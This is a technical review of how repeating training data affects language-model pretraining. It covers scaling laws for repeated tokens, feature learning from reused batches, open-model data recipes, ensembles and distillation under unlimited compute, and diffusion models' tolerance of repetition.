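Yan and colleagues also tested their claim on a language model with about 0.3 billion parameters. They trained it for 100 epochs on each of five amounts of web text, from 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, and compared the results with one run on 200 billion fresh tokens. The longest of the repeated runs therefore processed 200 billion tokens too. For the first few epochs, repeated text was worth nearly as much as fresh text. The team then recorded the epoch at which E first fell below three-quarters of K. With N in billions of tokens, this saturation point was close to

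$$0.80\log N+5.21$$

With natural logarithms, that is about 4 epochs for 0.2 billion tokens and nearly 6 for 2 billion. The trend is in the direction the theory predicts, and it conflicts with an empirical formula by Muennighoff and colleagues in which the value of repetition depends only on the number of passes. But the effect is slight, and the evidence comes from five datasets spanning a tenfold range in size. The experiment also used the same model throughout, so larger datasets were also larger relative to the model, and either absolute or relative size could explain the trend.

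These runs used a constant learning rate, to match the theorem. When the team added a final epoch with a falling rate to runs on four of the datasets, the saturation point rose more steeply with N, as 2.35 log N + 5.25. This fits the long-tailed version of the theory better than the simple one, in which decay removes the growth with N. The result is rougher, though, and puts the smallest dataset's saturation point at about 1.5 epochs, which is shorter than any of the repeated runs. Extrapolated to a trillion tokens, the first formula gives about 11 epochs and the second about 21, so neither is reliable for training at that scale.

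### Finding features with a repeated batch

In linear regression the features are given, and the model only has to weigh them. A neural network also has to find useful features, and repetition can also help with that. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer whose inputs are lists of d random numbers. The label y depends only on z, the input's position along one unknown direction. The network has to find that direction before it can learn how y depends on z.

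The difficulty of the search depends on how directly the labels are related to z. If y = z, the labels correlate with z itself, and a simple average over the examples points in the right direction. If y = z², large labels occur equally often on both sides of zero, so this average is zero and only z² shows a correlation. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, give y = z³ − 3z as a harder case. Here the label has the same sign as z when z is far from zero and the opposite sign when it is close. The two regions cancel exactly, and the labels correlate with neither z nor z². The information exponent is, roughly, the lowest power of z with which the labels do correlate. For these three functions it is 1, 2 and 3. (The exact definition uses a standard family of polynomials, the Hermite polynomials, in place of plain powers.)

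In d dimensions, a network's random initial weights have an overlap of only about 1/√d with the hidden direction. With information exponent ℓ, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to this overlap raised to the power ℓ − 1, so for high exponents it is tiny compared with the noise. When ℓ is above 2, ordinary single-pass training, one example at a time, needs on the order of d^(ℓ−1) examples, or about 25 million for z³ − 3z in 5,000 dimensions.

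Dandi and colleagues simulated this case with batches of 15,000 examples. The network learned nothing about the hidden direction when they used a fresh batch at every step, but it had a clear overlap with that direction after two steps on the same batch. Replacing the repeated examples with fresh ones made the result worse, so the data gain was negative. That cannot happen in the taxi example, where new journeys are always at least as good as old ones.

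They call the explanation "hidden progress". In the first step, each example moves a hidden unit's weights slightly along its input, by an amount that depends on its label. Averaged over the batch, these moves contain almost nothing along the hidden direction, because the labels do not correlate with z. But they do change the unit's response to each example in the batch, in a way that depends on that example's label. A second step on fresh inputs cannot use this change, because random inputs in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another. When the second step reuses the same batch, the changed responses affect the size of each example's gradient. The label then enters the calculation twice, and the second step in effect uses a nonlinear function of it.

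Such a function can correlate with z even when the label itself does not. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y times z is 0, but the average of y³ times z is 324. Cubing gives more weight to the largest labels, and those have the same sign as z. If a researcher knew a suitable transformation in advance, single-pass training on the transformed labels would find the direction too. The examples therefore contain enough information, but the ordinary gradient doesn't use it in a single pass. Repeating the examples lets training use that information without anyone choosing the transformation.

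The trick has limits. The function z⁴ − 6z² + 3 gives the same label for z and −z, so no transformation of the label can correlate with z. Dandi and colleagues proved that neither fresh nor repeated batches of this size find the direction in any fixed number of steps. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, allowed the number of steps to grow with d. Their method takes two gradient steps on each example in immediate succession and then discards it. They proved that this finds the hidden direction for every polynomial target with at most about d log² d examples. In 5,000 dimensions that is roughly 360,000, where ordinary single-pass training on z⁴ − 6z² + 3 would need around 10¹¹. (Both figures ignore constants.)

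Ordinary single-pass training is a weak baseline, though. Bruna and Hsu describe a smoothed version that needs only about d^(ℓ/2) examples, or 25 million for the same function. Some targets, such as sparse parities, also stay hard with repetition. In a sparse parity, the label is +1 or −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of a few chosen inputs are negative. Because the label has only two possible values, applying a nonlinear transformation to it doesn't help.

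These results come from a much simpler setting than a deep network trained on text. The proofs assume unstructured Gaussian inputs, a target that depends on a handful of directions, and a single hidden layer whose output weights stay fixed while it learns those directions. They concern the first sign of a useful feature, although Dandi and colleagues show that the network can then learn the whole function from a number of further examples proportional to d. Arnaboldi and colleagues also repeat each example immediately, whereas a second epoch of pretraining returns to a text after thousands of steps on other material. The results do not explain why some networks improve long after they have fitted their training data.

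The linear theory is closer to practice in that it covers whole epochs and makes a prediction that Yan and colleagues could test on a language model. But it treats the features as fixed, and Lin and colleagues leave the extension to neural networks open. Dandi and colleagues point out that examples in real datasets often resemble one another, so a network may already get some of the benefit of repetition on its first pass.

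## How many passes are useful when pretraining a language model?

Until about 2023, most developers of large language models made a single pass over their training data and treated repeated text as a flaw. Two sets of experiments seemed to support this approach, but both repeated text far more than a developer short of text would normally choose to.

### Early warnings against repetition

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In their main runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from repeating a small sample of text. A sample equal to 1% of the training tokens appeared 10 times, and one equal to 0.01% appeared 1,000 times.

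A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data was repeated about 100 times, taking the place of a tenth of the fresh text. Its held-out loss was then about as high as that of a model half its size. The repetition itself must have done harm, because the loss of fresh text can't explain so large an effect. By the Chinchilla law, training such a model on 90 billion tokens instead of 100 billion would raise its loss by less than 0.01, while halving its size would raise it by about 0.1.

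An intermediate number of repeats did the most harm, while a few repeats or a very large number did little. The harm peaked where the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero, meaning it had nearly memorised the sample. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that samples in this middle range are small enough to memorise but large enough that memorising them uses up much of the model's capacity.

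Repeated data also did more harm than held-out loss showed. The team measured how well models predicted a paragraph of *Harry Potter* that appeared 11 times in a row, a task that mostly requires copying. With 3% of tokens repeated at the worst frequency, models copied about as well as ordinary models a third of their size, although their general loss was equivalent to that of models only slightly smaller. Repetition also damaged induction heads, parts of the network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

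Larger models reached the harmful range after fewer repeats. Extrapolating this trend, Hernandez and colleagues predicted significant harm to models with hundreds of billions of parameters from text repeated as little as twice. (The prediction assumes 100 billion training tokens, and they expected longer training to soften the effect.)

*To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023) tested the effect of repeating a whole dataset by training versions of T5, a Google language model, on each token of web text once, 64 times or 256 times, with total compute held fixed. Heavy repetition led to overfitting, which was worse in larger models and milder with larger datasets. Dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random parts of the network at each step, reduced the damage.

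### The effective-data law

A developer with too little text is more likely to go through all of it two, four or perhaps ten times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested this case in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens in total. The text came from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Each run had a learning-rate schedule matched to its length, and the smaller datasets were subsets of the larger ones.

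Their main comparison used the equal-steps design. Each model had 8.7 billion parameters and processed 178 billion tokens, but the number of unique tokens ranged from 178 billion (one pass) down to 4 billion (44 passes). Four passes over 44 billion tokens gave a final loss only 0.5% higher than a single pass over fresh text. With 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training. The team also tested models with 4.2 billion parameters on 19 language tasks, training five models from different random starting points for each amount of data. Scores did not change significantly up to about four passes and then fell.

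Half a percent is about 0.01 in loss. By the single-pass law that the team used for C4, training on 178 billion fresh tokens instead of 44 billion would lower the loss by about 0.10. Roughly nine-tenths of that improvement therefore comes from optimisation.

To generalise from such runs, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction of the repeat before it. Adding up the repeats gives a geometric series, which they approximated with an exponential. For U unique tokens and R repeats after the first pass, the effective data is

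$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

The constant R* came out at about 15.4, which makes each repeat worth roughly 94% of the one before. The formula gives these values:

| Passes | Effective data, in multiples of the dataset | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 39% |
| 64 | 16.1 | 2% |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0% |

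Four passes over a dataset are nearly as good as one pass over four times as much text, but 64 passes achieve little more than 30 or 40. These estimates use the same constant for every dataset, although the useful number of passes probably rises slowly with dataset size, as Yan and colleagues found.

The full law replaces D in the Chinchilla formula with D′, and it also discounts parameters. A model much larger than the best size for one pass over the unique tokens counts as having fewer parameters than it really has:

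$$N' = U_N + U_N R_N^*\left(1-e^{-R_N/R_N^*}\right)$$

Here U_N is the smaller of that best size and the model's actual size, R_N is the number of parameters beyond U_N divided by U_N, and the fitted constant R_N* is about 5.3. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model on four passes, the law predicts a loss about 0.7% higher than with fresh text, and nearly three-quarters of that increase comes from the discount on parameters.

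The number of worthwhile passes also depends on whether the developer is short of text or compute. With 100 million unique tokens, the best model for a single pass has about 7 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues cut the loss by more than half by using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and about 20 to 60 passes. A model with 146 million parameters did best at 59 passes. But using 20 times the parameters and 20 times the passes takes 400 times the compute. A developer who could obtain more text would not train this way, though it might be the only option for a language with very little written material.

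The formula's predicted loss can flatten out but never rise, because more repeats always increase D′, if only slightly, and a larger D′ always lowers the predicted loss. In real runs, the loss did rise. Some runs on 100 million tokens showed double descent, with the loss increasing at around 200 passes before falling again. Muennighoff and colleagues left most of these runs out of the 182 they used to fit the formula.

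They used a law that never predicts harm because a developer who sees the loss rising can stop or choose a smaller model, and because they expected better regularisation to turn the rise into a plateau. This argument works for a run already in progress, but it is weaker for planning. The developer has to choose the model size and the length of the learning-rate schedule before training starts, and a law that never predicts harm can't show which choices would raise the loss.

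### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues count the benefit and the harm of repetition separately. Their law treats every repeated token as fresh in the Chinchilla formula and then adds a penalty:

$$L = E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}}+P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

N/U is the number of parameters per unique token, a rough measure of the model's capacity to memorise its training text. P is the only new constant. With no repeats, the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary Chinchilla law.

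The team trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 passes. The runs with repetition used models with 25 million to 500 million parameters and 50 million to 800 million unique tokens. The new law explained 95% of the variance in loss among these repeated runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data law refitted to the same runs.

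A more flexible version has four new constants and explains over 99%. In this version the penalty grows with R to the power 1.68, so doubling the number of repeats more than triples the damage. It also grows faster than in proportion to model size. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the fitted constants give these losses:

| Passes | Overfitting penalty | Predicted loss | Predicted loss if every token were fresh |
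|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 3.55 | 3.54 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 3.30 | 3.27 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 3.21 | 3.07 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 3.41 | 2.92 |

At eight passes, the optimisation gain is 0.69, and the data gain and the penalty are both 0.13. At 16 passes, the model does worse than at four.

In terms of effective data, these losses make four passes worth about 3.6 datasets, close to the 3.7 of the older law. Sixteen passes are worth only about 2.7, where the older formula for D′ gives 10.6. The two laws give similar values for light repetition but very different ones when a relatively large model repeats a small dataset many times. A model with 25 million parameters would have a penalty of only 0.02 after 16 passes over the same text, and would do best with more passes than Lovelace and colleagues tested.

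The severity of the penalty differs between laboratories' runs. When the team fitted the law to the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, it again beat the effective-data law, but P was only about an eighth as large as in the team's own runs. The exponent on R in the flexible version fell to 1.04, so the damage grew almost in proportion to the number of repeats. The difference in training text may not be the main cause, since moving to a more heavily filtered web corpus changed P by only 5% in the team's own experiments. The two sets of runs also differed in architecture, tokenisation and other settings.

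A harder test of a scaling law is whether its advice leads to a good model. Lovelace and colleagues asked each law for the best model size and number of passes for a given dataset and compute budget, then trained the recommended models. They reported the results as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 18 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. These are the results for 500 million unique tokens:

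| Law behind the recommendation | Choice for 10¹⁹ operations | Perplexity | Choice for 2 × 10¹⁹ operations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as fresh | 390 million parameters, 8 passes | 18.95 | 700 million parameters, 10 passes | 20.44 |
| Effective data and parameters | 550 million parameters, 6 passes | 18.65 | 950 million parameters, 7 passes | 19.34 |
| Overfitting penalty (four constants) | 700 million parameters, 5 passes | 18.48 | 2.2 billion parameters, 3 passes | 17.73 |

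At the smaller budget, the three models' final losses are within 0.03 of one another. At the larger budget, the model chosen by the new law has a loss 0.09 and 0.14 lower than the other two. This is far more than chance would explain, since rerunning one configuration changed the loss by about 0.002. Doubling the compute made the models chosen by the two older laws worse. The best model has more than four times as many parameters as any in the repeated runs used to fit the new law, so the law extrapolated successfully.

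### Larger models or more passes?

This advice contradicts that of Muennighoff and colleagues, who recommended spending extra compute on more passes before more parameters. They had also tested their recommendation, using 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations. A model with 6.3 billion parameters trained for 9.7 passes reached a loss of 2.359. The allocation calculated from the Chinchilla law, 8.7 billion parameters and 7.1 passes, gave 2.376. According to the journal version (2025), the smaller model also did better on benchmarks.

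Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants of the underlying Chinchilla law. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted these to data points that Hoffmann and colleagues published for C4, not to their own runs. Muennighoff's and Hoffmann's teams used different tokenisation and training code, so the constants did not transfer well. They explain only 71% of the variance in the 29 single-pass runs, where repetition can't be causing the poor fit. Constants fitted to those runs explain 99%.

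With the wrong baseline, the discount on excess parameters had compensated for much of the error. When Lovelace and colleagues corrected the baseline, R_N* rose from 5.3 to 3,294, which is effectively no discount. The optimum under the effective-data law then also shifted towards larger models and fewer passes.

That convincingly explains why the two formulas gave opposite advice, but it doesn't change the result of comparing the two trained models directly. The smaller model won, though only by 0.017 in a single pair of runs. Muennighoff's pair also had about three to four unique tokens per parameter, while the winning models in the later tests had fewer than one. Overfitting is a much greater danger with so little data per parameter, so the advice to prefer larger models has good support only where text is extremely scarce. A developer with many users may choose a smaller model simply because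 it costs less to run.

The choice also depends on regularisation. Strong weight decay cuts P by 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. Raising weight decay to 30 times the standard strength cuts P by a factor of 29, but it also raises the irreducible loss E from 1.84 to 2.79. Moderately strong weight decay is therefore worthwhile only when there is enough compute for overfitting to become the main obstacle. For 250 million unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues estimate that this happens at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

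At 10¹⁹ operations, well past that point, the law predicts that 3 billion parameters and two passes work best under standard weight decay. The resulting model had a perplexity of 23.13, slightly worse than the 22.91 reached with half the compute. Under strong weight decay, the predicted best is 1 billion parameters and six passes, which gave a perplexity of 20.34. Changing the weight decay tripled the predicted best number of passes for the same text and compute. Recipes that tune regularisation more carefully, or average several models, can benefit from still more compute on the same text.

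### What published recipes repeat

Developers of commercial models rarely say how often they repeat their data, so most of the evidence on current practice comes from open projects. Most of these projects set the number of repeats separately for each source, and training reported as "one epoch" can include a good deal of repetition.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 7-billion-parameter model made one pass over a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model stopped slightly earlier, at 5.5 trillion. But the mix contains extra copies of the better documents. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, repeating documents according to their quality worked better than the simpler method of using every document above a quality threshold equally often. A later training stage, on 100 billion tokens, draws again on the highest-quality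 pretraining text.

The number of repeats for one source follows from its share of the mix. In the notation of *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), if a source has D_target unique tokens and receives a share h of the D_total tokens in a run, the model goes through it

$$r=\frac{h\,D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

times. A source of 10 billion tokens that makes up 2% of a 6-trillion-token run appears 12 times. If the developer doubles the length of the run and keeps the same mix, the model goes through that source 24 times, even though the larger sources may still be far from exhausted.

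*K2-V2* (2025), a report on another open model, describes a training mix in which the number of repeats depends on how often a document occurs on the web. The developers removed duplicates but kept count of them, and treated the count as an indirect sign of quality. A web document with two to five copies appears three times in the mix, one with up to 100 appears five times, one with up to 1,000 appears eight times, and anything more common appears ten times. Documents repeated eight or ten times make up only about 0.3% of the mix.

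Other developers repeat an entire high-quality corpus. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained for four passes over about 570 billion tokens of filtered web text, for a total of 2.28 trillion. The stated reason is that repeating good text can work better than a single pass over a larger corpus of lower average quality. That may well be true, but Muennighoff and colleagues tested a different claim, because they compared repeated text with fresh text of the same kind.

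Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, made a similar choice on a much larger scale. They trained their model, Soofi S, on about 27 trillion tokens, repeating the best tier of web text and some synthetic web text for several epochs and leaving out the medium-quality tiers. The main stage processed about 20 trillion tokens from a pool of 23 trillion, but the 23 trillion includes the repeats, so the model trained on some documents several times in less than one pass over the pool.

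Not every recent recipe repeats text. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports training on 400 billion of the roughly 450 billion tokens collected, or 0.89 of a pass over each source, with no document repeated. However, the mix combined two large web collections without removing the overlap between them, so it probably contained near-copies of some pages.

None of these recipes includes a comparison with the same model trained on fresh text of equal quality, so they are better evidence of what developers believe than of what repetition achieves. The controlled experiments support four passes over a whole corpus, but the evidence for repeating selected documents five, eight or ten times is weaker. The K2-V2 team set its numbers by rule of thumb, with some guidance from small-scale experiments, yet both Hernandez and colleagues and Lovelace and colleagues found that repetition can harm larger models at levels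 that smaller ones tolerate. A number of repeats that looks safe in a small trial may therefore be too high for the final model.

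## How far can extra computation replace missing data?

A developer with a fixed corpus and spare computing power can train for longer, train a larger model or train several models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* tested how far each approach lowers the held-out loss when computation is unlimited. The Stanford team behind it used 200 million tokens of web text, a corpus small enough that they could use hundreds of times the computation of a single pass. Q Labs, a company, has since extended the idea using 100 million tokens. Both teams got much more out of their text than a few ordinary passes would, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline.

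### Stronger weight decay

The Stanford team started from a standard recipe with a weight decay of 0.1. A model with 300 million parameters did best at about eight passes over the data and then overfitted. Larger models helped little, even with the learning rate and number of passes tuned for each size. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75.

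They then tuned the weight decay as well, changing one setting at a time until no single change gave a better model. The best values were up to 32 times the usual one:

| Parameters | Passes | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, every increase in size lowered the loss. Each size needed its own search, because the steady improvement disappeared when the team reused the smallest model's weight decay for all sizes. Such strong regularisation suits only models that are very large for their corpus. The best weight decay fell as the team added text, but stayed at about 0.8 when the ratio of parameters to tokens was constant.

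With N for the number of parameters in billions, the losses followed

$$L(N)=3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

The team treats 3.43 as the best loss that this recipe can reach on this text with a single model of any size. Doubling the model's size roughly halves the gap between its loss and 3.43, and the largest model is already within about 0.04. The team compares recipes by such limits because, if computing power is unlimited, it doesn't matter how much a recipe needs to get close to its limit.

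### Why several models beat one large one

An ensemble offers a lower limit. The Stanford ensembles consist of models that differ only in their random starting parameters and in the order of the training text. To predict a token, the team averages the members' log-probabilities and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. A little algebra gives the loss of K members on any token:

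$$L_{\text{ensemble}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}L_i-\ln\frac{1}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{v}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{K}p_i(v)\Big)^{1/K}$$

Here L_i is the loss of member i, p_i(v) is the probability it gives to token v, and the sum in Z covers the whole vocabulary. Z equals 1 if all members give the same probabilities and is smaller if they disagree. The ensemble's loss is therefore never higher than the average loss of its members, and the more they disagree, the further it falls below that average. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and two members give the right one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their average loss is 0.40, while the ensemble gives the right token a probability of 0.75, for a loss of 0.29.

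As the number of members (K) in an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models grows, its loss approaches 3.34. Three members are enough to get below 3.43, the limit for a single model as its size grows.

The best single models turned out not to be the best members. With twice as many passes and half the weight decay, a 300-million-parameter model has a loss of 3.71 on its own, well above the 3.57 of the best single model of that size. But these overfitted models disagree more. Eight of them reach 3.32 together, and the limit falls to 3.27. (Training those eight takes 256 passes in total, or about 32 times the computation of the best model under the standard recipe.)

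To explain why models trained on the same text disagree in a useful way, the team points to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which examples contain several clues and a single network tends to learn only some of them. For example, a network might be trained to recognise positive restaurant reviews, where 80% of the reviews contain two reliable clues, such as praise for the food and a plan to return. Another 10% contain only the first clue and 10% only the second. A network that happens to learn the first clue fits 90% of its training examples and can memorise the rest. Its gradients are then close to zero, so it never learns the second clue and has to guess on new reviews that contain only that clue. A network with a different random start may learn the second clue instead. Together, the two networks classify every review correctly, because when one gives even odds, the other's prediction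 determines the answer.

One experiment fits this theory. When the team trained ten models jointly on the loss of their combined prediction, the result was only 0.02 better than a single model. According to the theory, once some of the models have learned a clue, the shared loss is already low, so the gradients no longer push the others to learn a different one. The evidence is indirect, and the theory describes a simplified classification problem.

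### What the fivefold figure rests on

Making the members larger as well as more numerous lowers the estimated limit to 3.17. To express this as data efficiency, the team ran the standard recipe on up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the losses. According to that curve, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the limit.

Nobody has trained a model with a loss of 3.17. It is safer to rely on results from models that the team did train. The best ensemble, made up of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, has a data efficiency of 3.75, and the best single model has 2.09.

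The multiplier also makes a moderate improvement in loss look very large. If two recipes follow the curves E + A₁/D^α and E + A₂/D^α, the first needs

$$\left(\frac{A_1}{A_2}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

times as much data as the second. The fitted values of α are only 0.23 to 0.24, and the irreducible loss E is about 1.9. Going from 3.75 to 3.17 removes about a third of the loss above E, and with so small an exponent a third becomes a factor of five.

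The formula gives the same factor for a corpus of any size, so the team predicts that the advantage will persist with more text. But each curve has three constants and is fitted to only four data points. For the combined recipe, those points are extrapolations, first to unlimited members and then to unlimited parameters. In a limited check, changing the random seed moved the single-model limit by up to 0.02, and the team recommends taking all the limits "with a grain of salt".

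The choice of formula matters too. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, point out that in a law of the Chinchilla form, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for every model size. In their runs, with settings tuned for each case, large models gained more from extra text than small ones. They propose a law in which the two shortages interact, with U for the number of unique tokens:

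$$L=E+\left(x^{\rho}+y^{\rho}\right)^{\alpha/\rho},\qquad x=\frac{a}{N},\qquad y=\frac{b}{U^{1/(1+\alpha)}}$$

Here x measures the shortage of parameters and y the shortage of text, while E, a, b, α and ρ are fitted constants.

This law had a typical error of 0.008 on the Stanford results, compared with 0.040 for the Chinchilla form. But when Xu and colleagues fitted the law to their own runs, they got an E of 0.31. That would mean a perfect predictor typically gives the next token of web text a probability of 74%, which is hard to believe. A law can evidently fit the measured range very well and still be unreliable far outside it.

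Repeated tuning is a smaller worry. The Stanford team chose its settings and reported its results on the same 4 million tokens of held-out text, which makes the reported losses slightly too low. But the loss varied by only about 0.008 between runs that differed only in their random seed, so this bias can't explain improvements of several tenths. The best ensemble also beat the best unregularised model by more than 9% on average on the three benchmarks, which weren't used for tuning.

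### Putting the gain into one small model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one member. Distillation, which trains one model to match the predictions of another, avoids most of that extra computation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* distils an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models by having them generate text without a prompt, then training a new model of the same size on a mix of real and generated text. The mix is one part real text, repeated 16 times, to nine parts generated text, or about 33 billion tokens in all. The new model's loss is 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model, so it keeps 83% of the ensemble's gain.

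Self-distillation, in which the teacher and student are the same size, also worked. A single teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student with a loss of 3.44. The teacher had the overfitted settings that suit ensembles, so the fairer comparison is with the best ordinary model of that size, and the student's loss was 0.13 lower than that model's. The student needed real text as well as generated text, because a student trained only on generated text had a loss of 4.07, worse than its teacher. Self-distillation may work because the student picks up the teacher's clues from the generated text and different ones from the real text, so that it acts somewhat like an ensemble of two.

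### The mathematics test

The same team also tried the methods on a model that had already gone through pretraining, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They continued its training on web pages about mathematics, using 4 billion tokens of a 73-billion-token collection, and measured average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks:

| Further training | Tokens of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
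| None | 0 | 24.3% |
| Default settings, one pass | 4 billion | 30.6% |
| Smaller batches, one pass | 4 billion | 34.5% |
| Smaller batches, four passes | 4 billion | 35.8% |
| Eight models with smaller batches and four passes | 4 billion | 40.6% |
| Default settings, one pass | 73 billion | 39.2% |

The team reports this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, and the figure is too generous. The run on 73 billion tokens kept the default batch size, although smaller batches alone had added nearly 4 points on the small corpus. If they had added even half as much on the large one, the large corpus would have won. Most of the ensemble's lead also comes from one benchmark of the three, GSM8K, where it scored 53.0% against 49.5%. And the eight models together processed about 128 billion tokens, so they used more computation than the run they beat. (The abstract on the website of the ICLR 2026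 conference, where *Pre-training under infinite compute* appeared, leaves the 17.5 out.)

The test still shows that computation can make up for a good deal of missing text in a specialised field. Running all eight models as an ensemble may not be necessary, since averaging their parameters instead of their predictions gave a single model that scored 41.3%. This works only because all eight started from the same pretrained model. Averaging the parameters of models trained from scratch gave results close to chance.

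### From 256 passes to 960

Q Labs runs Slowrun, a public challenge to reach the lowest loss with 100 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for the challenge that uses a model with 1.8 billion parameters and gets many ensemble members from a few training runs.

Each run is divided into cycles of two passes over the data. In each cycle, the learning rate falls to 8% of its peak, the team saves a copy of the model, and the rate jumps back up. The high rate moves the parameters far enough that the next copy makes somewhat different errors. Weight decay rises as the learning rate falls, so it is strongest just before each copy is saved.

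From the ninth cycle on, the model also learns from the previous copy, which the team calls chain distillation. The loss becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{text}}+\alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{previous}}\,\|\,p_{\text{current}}\right)$$

where L_text is the usual loss on the real text and KL measures how far the current model's probabilities are from those of the previous copy. T flattens both sets of probabilities slightly, and α is 0.45. No generated text is involved. The real text shows only which token came next, whereas the previous copy's probabilities also indicate which others would have been plausible.

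Finally, the team fits a weight for each copy so that the weighted average of their predictions has the lowest loss on a small piece of held-out text. This picks copies that complement one another. In a selection of eight, only two were among the eight best individual copies.

Slowrun converts losses into data efficiency using a reference curve from nanochat, an open recipe for small language models. The first two multipliers below come from applying the same curve to single models that Mandal and colleagues trained in the ordinary way.

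| Total passes | Method | Loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One model | 3.802 | 2.3 |
| 4 | One model | 3.365 | 4.0 |
| 256 | Plain average of eight models | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| 256 | q0, two runs | 3.003 | 12.0 |
| 960 | q0, five runs | 2.987 | 12.9 |

Going from one pass over the data to four lowered the loss by 0.44, while going from 256 to 960, a 3.75-fold increase, lowered it by 0.016. In that last step, the models processed another 70 billion tokens to get the same gain as from about 91 million new ones, or nearly 800 repeated tokens for each new token replaced. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 65.7% to 66.0%, well within the margin of error. At this stage a better method helps more than extra computation, since the loss at 256 passes would have been 0.025 higher without chain distillation.

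Ensembles are also worthwhile only when the computation budget is large enough. With a budget of four passes in total, an ensemble of four models trained for one pass each reached 3.69, much worse than the 3.37 of one model trained for all four.

The multipliers depend on a weak baseline. The nanochat curve starts at a loss of 4.73 for 100 million tokens, so the Slowrun model reaches a data efficiency of 2.3 after a single ordinary pass. That part of the 12.9 comes from differences in the model and its settings. At the same number of passes, q0's improvement over the plain eight-model ensemble is equivalent to having about 1.2 times the data.

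Held-out text may also have leaked into the result. The weights come from about 132,000 tokens that no copy trained on, so q0 uses 0.13% more text than its budget. That is too little to matter, and the reported loss comes from a separate set of 10 million tokens. But the team also used this second set to decide how many copies to combine, and it tried nine values of α and seven of T at the 256-pass budget. Picking the best of many similar results makes the winner look better than it is. Repeated runs differ by only about 0.001, so the bias is probably no more than a few thousandths. That would barely affect the 0.044 lead over the plain ensemble, but it would matter more for the 0.016 gain from the last increase in computation.

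### Do diffusion models tolerate more repetition?

The models discussed so far are autoregressive, so they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to predict hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Training hides a random share of the tokens in a text, anywhere from none to all. The hidden positions change each time, so even the hundredth pass over a text gives the model new predictions to make.

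In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25 to 100 million tokens, for up to 800 passes. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model had a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 and showed no sign of overfitting. The team also fitted the effective-data law of Muennighoff and colleagues, in which the constant R* determines how slowly repeated text loses its value. R* was 494 to 513 for diffusion models and 31 to 32 for autoregressive models, depending on the fitting step. Taken literally, these values imply that repetition could make a corpus as useful as fresh text about 500 times its size for a diffusion model, and about 33 times its size for an autoregressive one.

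Diffusion models need a great deal of computation to overtake autoregressive models. After a single pass over the data they are much worse, and the computation they need to overtake grows as U^2.17, where U is the amount of unique text, so ten times the text requires about 150 times the computation. Even so, *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a crossover at a larger scale, in which a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook its autoregressive counterpart when trained on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, repeated to give about 1.5 trillion tokens in total.

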